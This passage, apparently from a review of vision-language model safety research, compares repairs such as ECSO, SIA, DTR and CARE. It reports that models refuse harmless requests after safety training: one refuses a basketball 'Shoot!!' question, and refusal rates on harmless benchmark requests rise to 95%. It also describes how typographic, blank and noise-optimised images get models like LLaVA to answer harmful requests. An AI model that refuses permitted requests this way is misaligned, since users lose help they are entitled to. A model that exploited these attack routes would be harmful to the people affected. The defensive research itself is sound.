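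*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports that steering only the first few steps of a text model's reasoning sharply reduced attack success, and that steering further steps added little. But like the soft prompt, this steering pushes the model towards safety from outside. None of these studies makes the model's own recognition of harm come earlier. A simple way to do so would be to move the warning that LLaVA writes at the end of a harmful answer to the beginning, then let the model continue. This would test whether recognising the harm sooner is enough to make LLaVA refuse, or whether it would still list the steps.

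## What repairs at different stages show about the fault

The soft prompt in *SafetyReminder* made LLaVA refuse, but this did not show why the model had failed to refuse before. Most repairs leave the same question open. A change at one stage that restores refusal may have supplied something the model lacked or removed something that interfered, and the fault could still lie at another stage. For example, telling a model in words that the traffic light is red will help whether the encoder lost the colour, the backbone could not read it, or the text tokens never retrieved it.

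Repairs that add no information about the picture show more about the fault. If weakening some of a model's visual tokens makes it refuse, the original input must already have contained enough information to trigger the refusal.

### Replacing the image with a caption

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) based its repair, ECSO, on two observations. First, adding a picture made most models answer malicious requests that they handled safely as text, an effect that Liu and colleagues also measured on VLSafe. Second, the models could judge finished answers accurately. Shown 1,000 replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them unsafe, LLaVA itself and ShareGPT4V-7B classified over 95% correctly, with or without the image.

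ECSO lets the model answer as usual, then asks it whether the answer is harmful. If the model says yes, it is given the user's question and writes a caption of the image, then answers again from the caption and question alone. The table shows the share of harmless replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight kinds of harm in MM-SafetyBench. The rate was 81.9% when the harmful request came as plain text.

| Image | Without ECSO | With ECSO |
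|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Typographic image | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| Both combined | 48.8% | 86.4% |

(The published table gives 31.7% and 32.1% as the averages for the last two rows without ECSO, but its scores for the eight kinds of harm average 48.1% and 48.8%, which also match the gains it reports.)

LLaVA wrote the captions itself, so its encoder and projector must have passed on the harmful words, and its backbone could read them when asked for a description. For these images, the words were not completely erased before the backbone. LLaVA may have failed to refuse at first because the visual tokens had a format that did not trigger refusal, because the original question did not lead the model to extract the words, or because the image blocked the refusal. A caption avoids all three problems, so the repair doesn't show which of them caused the first answer.

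ECSO changes the format and also tells the model, in its second prompt, to answer in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL way". Gou and colleagues think this instruction is why ECSO did better than plain text. When they put the image back beside the caption on VLSafe, LLaVA's harmless rate fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. ECSO had raised the rate by 71.3 points, so about 65 of those points did not depend on removing the image. The drop was larger on MM-SafetyBench, where most of the harm is in the image.

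The harmless rate for generated pictures is high even without ECSO, partly because LLaVA often misunderstands them. It responded to one such picture with the steps of an ordinary computer project, which is harmless but doesn't show that the model recognised a harmful request.

A caption inevitably leaves out some visual detail. This loss has little effect on ECSO in ordinary use because ECSO rarely replaces the image. LLaVA wrongly flagged only 0.5% to 1.2% of its answers on three general tests, and its MM-Vet score barely changed. Replacing every image with a caption, as the ShiftDC study did for comparison, lowered that score by several points. Writing the caption with the user's question in mind helps. When a user asked about two elephants, a caption written that way gave their positions, while a general caption omitted them and led to a wrong answer.

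### Inferring the intent before answering

ECSO can't help if the model doesn't flag its own answer as unsafe, which is common with joint hazards. In one SIUO example, the image shows a painting and the user asks which brush to use to add content to it. Mistral-Small-3.2 recommends a fine, soft brush.

*SIA* (Na, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) has the model infer the user's intent before answering. The model captions the image, then infers an intent from the caption and the question, guided by five worked examples. It then answers based on the image, caption, question and inferred intent. The table shows the share of safe replies on SIUO.

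| Model | No repair | ECSO | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 19.3% | 17.4% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 31.1% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 28.1% | 30.5% | 62.3% |

Removing the image from the last step made little difference, lowering LLaVA's rate of safe replies by 5 points and raising the other two models' rates by 2 or 3. So for these inputs, the image does not seem to have been blocking a refusal the models would otherwise have given. With the image left in place, adding the caption raised safe replies by 10 to 20 points, and adding the inferred intent raised them by another 14 or 15. The models needed text that spelled out what the image and the request meant together. This fits the finding by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues that missed hazards are lost between the image and the text after it.

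Some of the gain may come from an instruction in the final-answer prompt to reply safely and responsibly, which Na and colleagues did not test on its own. Their examples also encourage suspicion. One pairs an image of a political rally with a question about the signs held by "the people on the left", and describes the question as a possible attempt to target opponents. LLaVA's score for effective answers fell from 92.2% to 77.8%, although the other two models' scores stayed level or rose. The study reports no refusal rate for harmless questions that sound risky.

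### Lowering the weight of visual tokens

*Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, DTR, that needs no caption. DTR gives each visual token a weight between 0 and 1 and looks for weights that move the final token's hidden state back towards refusal.

Let $h(\alpha)$ be that hidden state when the $n$ visual tokens have weights $\alpha$, and $h(\mathbf{1})$ the ordinary state with every weight at 1. The direction $\hat d$ points from the average of 32 harmful text requests to the average of 32 harmless ones, so it is a refusal direction with the sign reversed. ShiftDC compares the image with its caption, whereas DTR estimates how much of the image's effect along this direction it could undo:

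$$\Delta^{*} = \max_{\alpha \in [0,1]^n} \big(h(\mathbf{1}) - h(\alpha)\big)^{\top} \hat d$$

After the same number of optimisation steps, this value was much larger for 100 harmful inputs from HADES than for 100 ordinary ones from MM-Vet. To choose the weights it will use, DTR minimises

$$h(\alpha)^{\top} \hat d \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert h(\mathbf{1}) - h(\alpha) \rVert$$

The second term penalises any change to the hidden state. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.1$ and new weights change the state by 10 units overall and move it 3 units towards refusal. The total falls by 3 for the move towards refusal and rises by 1 for the overall change, so the new weights are better. If the state moved only 0.5 units towards refusal on a harmless question, with the same overall change, the total would rise by 0.5 and the old weights would be better. DTR takes four optimisation steps and then discards the tokens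 with the lowest weights.

The next table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B. AdaShield is a defence that works through the prompt.

| Input | No defence | ShiftDC | AdaShield | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, generated image | 41.7% | 18.1% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| HADES, with typography and optimised noise | 80.8% | 32.4% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench, typographic image | 75.5% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
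| JailBreakV-28K, blank image | 47.3% | 29.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

A blank image contains no harm to recognise, so DTR must have helped there by weakening an interfering signal. DTR also helped with typographic images. It can't add information, so the harmful words in those images must have reached the backbone in a form that could contribute to a refusal, unless the text prompt was enough by itself. The prompt may sometimes have been enough. For example, one prompt in the benchmark asks for steps to perform the pictured activity "for fraudulent purposes", and weakening the image could make that phrase count for more.

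A low weight shows only that weakening the token moved the model towards refusal. Jiang and colleagues interpret the low-weight tokens as adversarial noise and the high-weight ones as the picture's meaning, but the method also works on images without optimised noise.

The size of DTR's benefit depends on the measure. For harmful text with safe images from VLGuard, 66.5% of the replies from a LLaVA model built on Llama 2 contained no phrase from a list of refusals, and DTR reduced that to 7.4%. But GPT-4o judged only 4.7% of the original replies harmful, and 3.1% with DTR. In this test, DTR mostly turned replies that were already harmless into explicit refusals.

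DTR raised the average time per question only from 3.65 to 4.01 seconds, compared with 10.66 for ShiftDC. With DTR, the same Llama 2 model kept its MM-Vet score for recognising things in pictures, but its mathematics score fell from 29.2 to 23.8 and its text-reading score from 33.4 to 30.6.

The researchers also gave all visual tokens the same reduced weight to show that the choice of tokens matters. At a weight of 0.5, the model described a man in a burning building as holding a fire extinguisher that was not there, and at 0.1 it invented a different scene. The researchers rate the description with DTR as accurate, but it contains the same nonexistent extinguisher.

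### Removing unsafe directions for each modality

Most steering methods use one direction, often taken from text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, which removes many directions, with one set estimated from visual tokens and another from text tokens.

The researchers first blocked different layers to find out where a repair should act. Attack success rose most when they blocked layers 12 to 14 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B or layers 16 to 18 of LLaVA-OneVision. In the LLaVA-OneVision layers, disabling the feed-forward part did more damage than making attention uniform. Since blocking these layers led to more harmful answers, they must normally help the model refuse, although the researchers describe them as a source of unsafe behaviour.

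CARE then collects feed-forward outputs from these layers for harmful and benign inputs, using the eighth of the tokens that a similarity measure ranks as most relevant. For a direction $u$, and covariance matrices $C_m$ for the harmful inputs and $C_b$ for the benign ones, it computes

$$\frac{u^{\top} C_m u}{u^{\top} C_b u}$$

The ratio is high when harmful inputs vary much more than benign ones along $u$. Unlike a refusal direction, the ratio doesn't reflect a shift that all harmful inputs share, because CARE subtracts each group's average first.

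The 256 directions with the highest ratios form the columns of a matrix $U$. CARE replaces the component of each output $h$ in these directions with a fraction $\beta$ of a benign one:

$$h' = (I - UU^{\top})\,h + \beta\, UU^{\top} h_{\text{benign}}$$

It does this once with the visual directions and once with the text directions, then takes a weighted average of the two results. (The formula removes the component exactly only if the columns of $U$ are perpendicular and have length one, which the procedure does not guarantee.)

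Leaving out one set of directions at a time shows what each set contributes. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-VL. The last two columns are for attacks with images altered by optimisation, in one case to make the model produce toxic text and in the other to make it follow harmful instructions.

| Directions removed | JailBreakV-28K | MM-SafetyBench | Optimised, toxic text | Optimised, harmful instructions |
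|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.00% | 36.29% | 61.11% | 73.18% |
| Random | 22.30% | 36.10% | 64.35% | 73.10% |
| Text only | 10.71% | 26.73% | 46.13% | 30.17% |
| Visual only | 14.30% | 17.46% | 15.51% | 27.45% |
| Both | 6.55% | 8.72% | 4.60% | 10.68% |

Images optimised for toxic text succeed 46.13% of the time without the visual directions, compared with 4.60% with them. Directions estimated from text tokens therefore miss most of these images' effect on the backbone. The random control makes it unlikely that CARE works just by disturbing the model.

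The text directions matter more than the visual ones only on JailBreakV-28K, which includes many jailbreaks written for language models. But they also help against images optimised for harmful instructions, whose success rate rises from 10.68% to 27.45% without them, almost as much as it does without the visual directions. The results for LLaVA-OneVision are similar but harder to trust, because the paper gives its attack success rate on JailBreakV-28K without the defence as 45.71% in one table and 22.03% in another.

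Both sets of directions act on the same feed-forward outputs, so this ablation distinguishes two kinds of trace in the backbone but does not show which stage produced them. For example, an optimised image can exploit the encoder and leave its trace in the backbone. Fu and colleagues also estimated the visual directions partly from optimised images, which gave CARE an advantage on that kind of attack. The MM-SafetyBench result is a better guide to ordinary inputs because the benchmark's pictures have no optimised noise. Removing the visual directions there raises the attack success rate from 8.72% to 26.73%, a smaller but still large increase.

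CARE lowered Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score by nearly 6%. Refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, also rose from 15.1% to 21.9%, according to the supplement to *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*.

### Training the backbone to refuse

Safety training can test the language model directly if the encoder and projector stay fixed. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, trained only the language model to correct a failure that depends on the form of the answer. They asked each harmful question about a picture twice, once requesting an answer in words and once requesting a box or point marking the relevant person or object. All five models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused less often when asked for a location.

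The training data contained 120 to 300 refusals and a few thousand harmless examples. The table shows refusal rates for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column comes from a version whose safety examples all had answers in words.

| Kind of harm | Words, before → after | Box, before → after | Box, after training on words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 78.0% → 92.9% | 9.7% → 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Social bias | 88.8% → 93.0% | 15.0% → 92.8% | 0.0% |
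| Physical safety around robots | 45.7% → 79.9% | 4.9% → 68.9% | 3.0% |

The model had refused many of these questions about the same pictures when answering in words, so the encoder and projector can't be why it fails to refuse when asked for a box. The gap between detecting harm and refusing is even clearer in another model, VisionReasoner-7B. On the questions about social bias, its written reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, but it then drew a box in over 99% of cases.

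The training carried over to robot safety, a kind of harm it had not covered. Training on refusals in words did not carry over to boxes, but training on boxes improved refusals in words. In both trained models, harmful requests moved towards the refusal direction, while harmless ones stayed close to other harmless requests.

These results are weaker evidence of how well the backbone reads hazards in pictures, because many of the requests state the harm in words. One request is for a place in a room where someone could use drugs without the staff noticing, and a model could learn to refuse it from the text alone.

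For reasoning models, what the training examples demonstrate also matters. Yousaf and colleagues had LLaVA-CoT write its own safety examples under different kinds of guidance, then trained it on them. The attack success rate after training was 40.5% when the guidance was a general safety reminder, 29.9% when it also covered the reasoning, and 1.7% when it covered the final decision too. So the model needed examples of refusing as well as of recognising harm, much as in *SafetyReminder*.

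### How training can make a model refuse too much

Their full method, Self-Guided Safety Alignment (SGSA), was partly a response to the side effects of earlier training sets. The next table compares LLaVA-CoT after training on each set. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refused, averaged over two benchmarks whose requests contain sensitive words or images.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Average on general tests |
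|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% | 61.5% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 93.2% | 60.3% |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% | 61.1% |
| SGSA | 1.7% | 55.9% | 62.2% |

VLGuard made the model refuse nearly every harmless request in these benchmarks but cost it only about one point on general tests.

In one example, the picture shows people playing basketball and the user asks whether the sentence "Shoot!!" is safe. After Think-in-Safety training, the model reasons that the picture suggests a sporting expression, but concludes that it should avoid ambiguity and refuses. As before, the model interprets the picture correctly but its answer does not reflect that interpretation, although here the result is the opposite, an unnecessary refusal.

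Training only the backbone doesn't prevent a model from refusing harmless requests. *SafeGRPO* (2025) kept the encoder and projector of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking fixed while training it on VLGuard and, separately, on Think-in-Safety. Shayegani and colleagues quote figures from that study showing that refusals of harmless requests in MOSSBench rose from 21.0% to 95.0% with VLGuard and to 64.0% with Think-in-Safety. Shayegani and colleagues' own training raised the rate for Qwen3-VL-8B only from 15.3% to 24.7%. The harmless examples in their training data account for much of the difference. When they left out the harmless examples answered in words, along with the matching refusals, the rate rose to 55.0%.

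### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it changes | Where it helps most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECSO | Replaces the image with text after an unsafe answer | Explicit harm and typographic images | Extra passes through the model; lost detail in flagged cases |
| SIA | Adds a caption and an inferred intent | Joint hazards | Extra passes for every request; less effective answers from one model |
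| DTR | Weights of visual tokens in the backbone | Typographic, blank and optimised images | About 10% more time; weaker mathematics and text reading |
| CARE | Feed-forward outputs in the middle layers | Optimised images | More refusals of harmless requests; lower MM-Vet score |
| Safety training | Weights of the backbone | Harms and answer formats like those in the training data | New training for each model; sometimes severe over-refusal |

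The attention repair for missed hazards would belong beside DTR in this table, since it also changes how much the backbone draws on particular visual tokens. But it strengthens tokens that indicate danger, whereas DTR weakens tokens that move the model away from refusal. Both can help because an image can interfere with a refusal in one case and supply the only evidence for it in another.

Training at either end of the model can help too. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned only the vision encoder, on safety data with noise added to the images, and substantially reduced attack success on noisy inputs. The study of boxes and points instead trained only the backbone. If the stage where a repair works were always the faulty one, these results would place the fault at opposite ends of the model. They are compatible because noise corrupts what the encoder passes on, while a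 request for a box changes only what the backbone has to do.

How much a repair helps also depends on how often the model fails without it. On HADES attacks that combined generated pictures, typography and optimised noise, DTR cut the attack success rate by 72 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 11.2% to 8.4% for the newer Llama 4 Scout. Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether DTR also made Llama 4 Scout refuse harmless requests more often.
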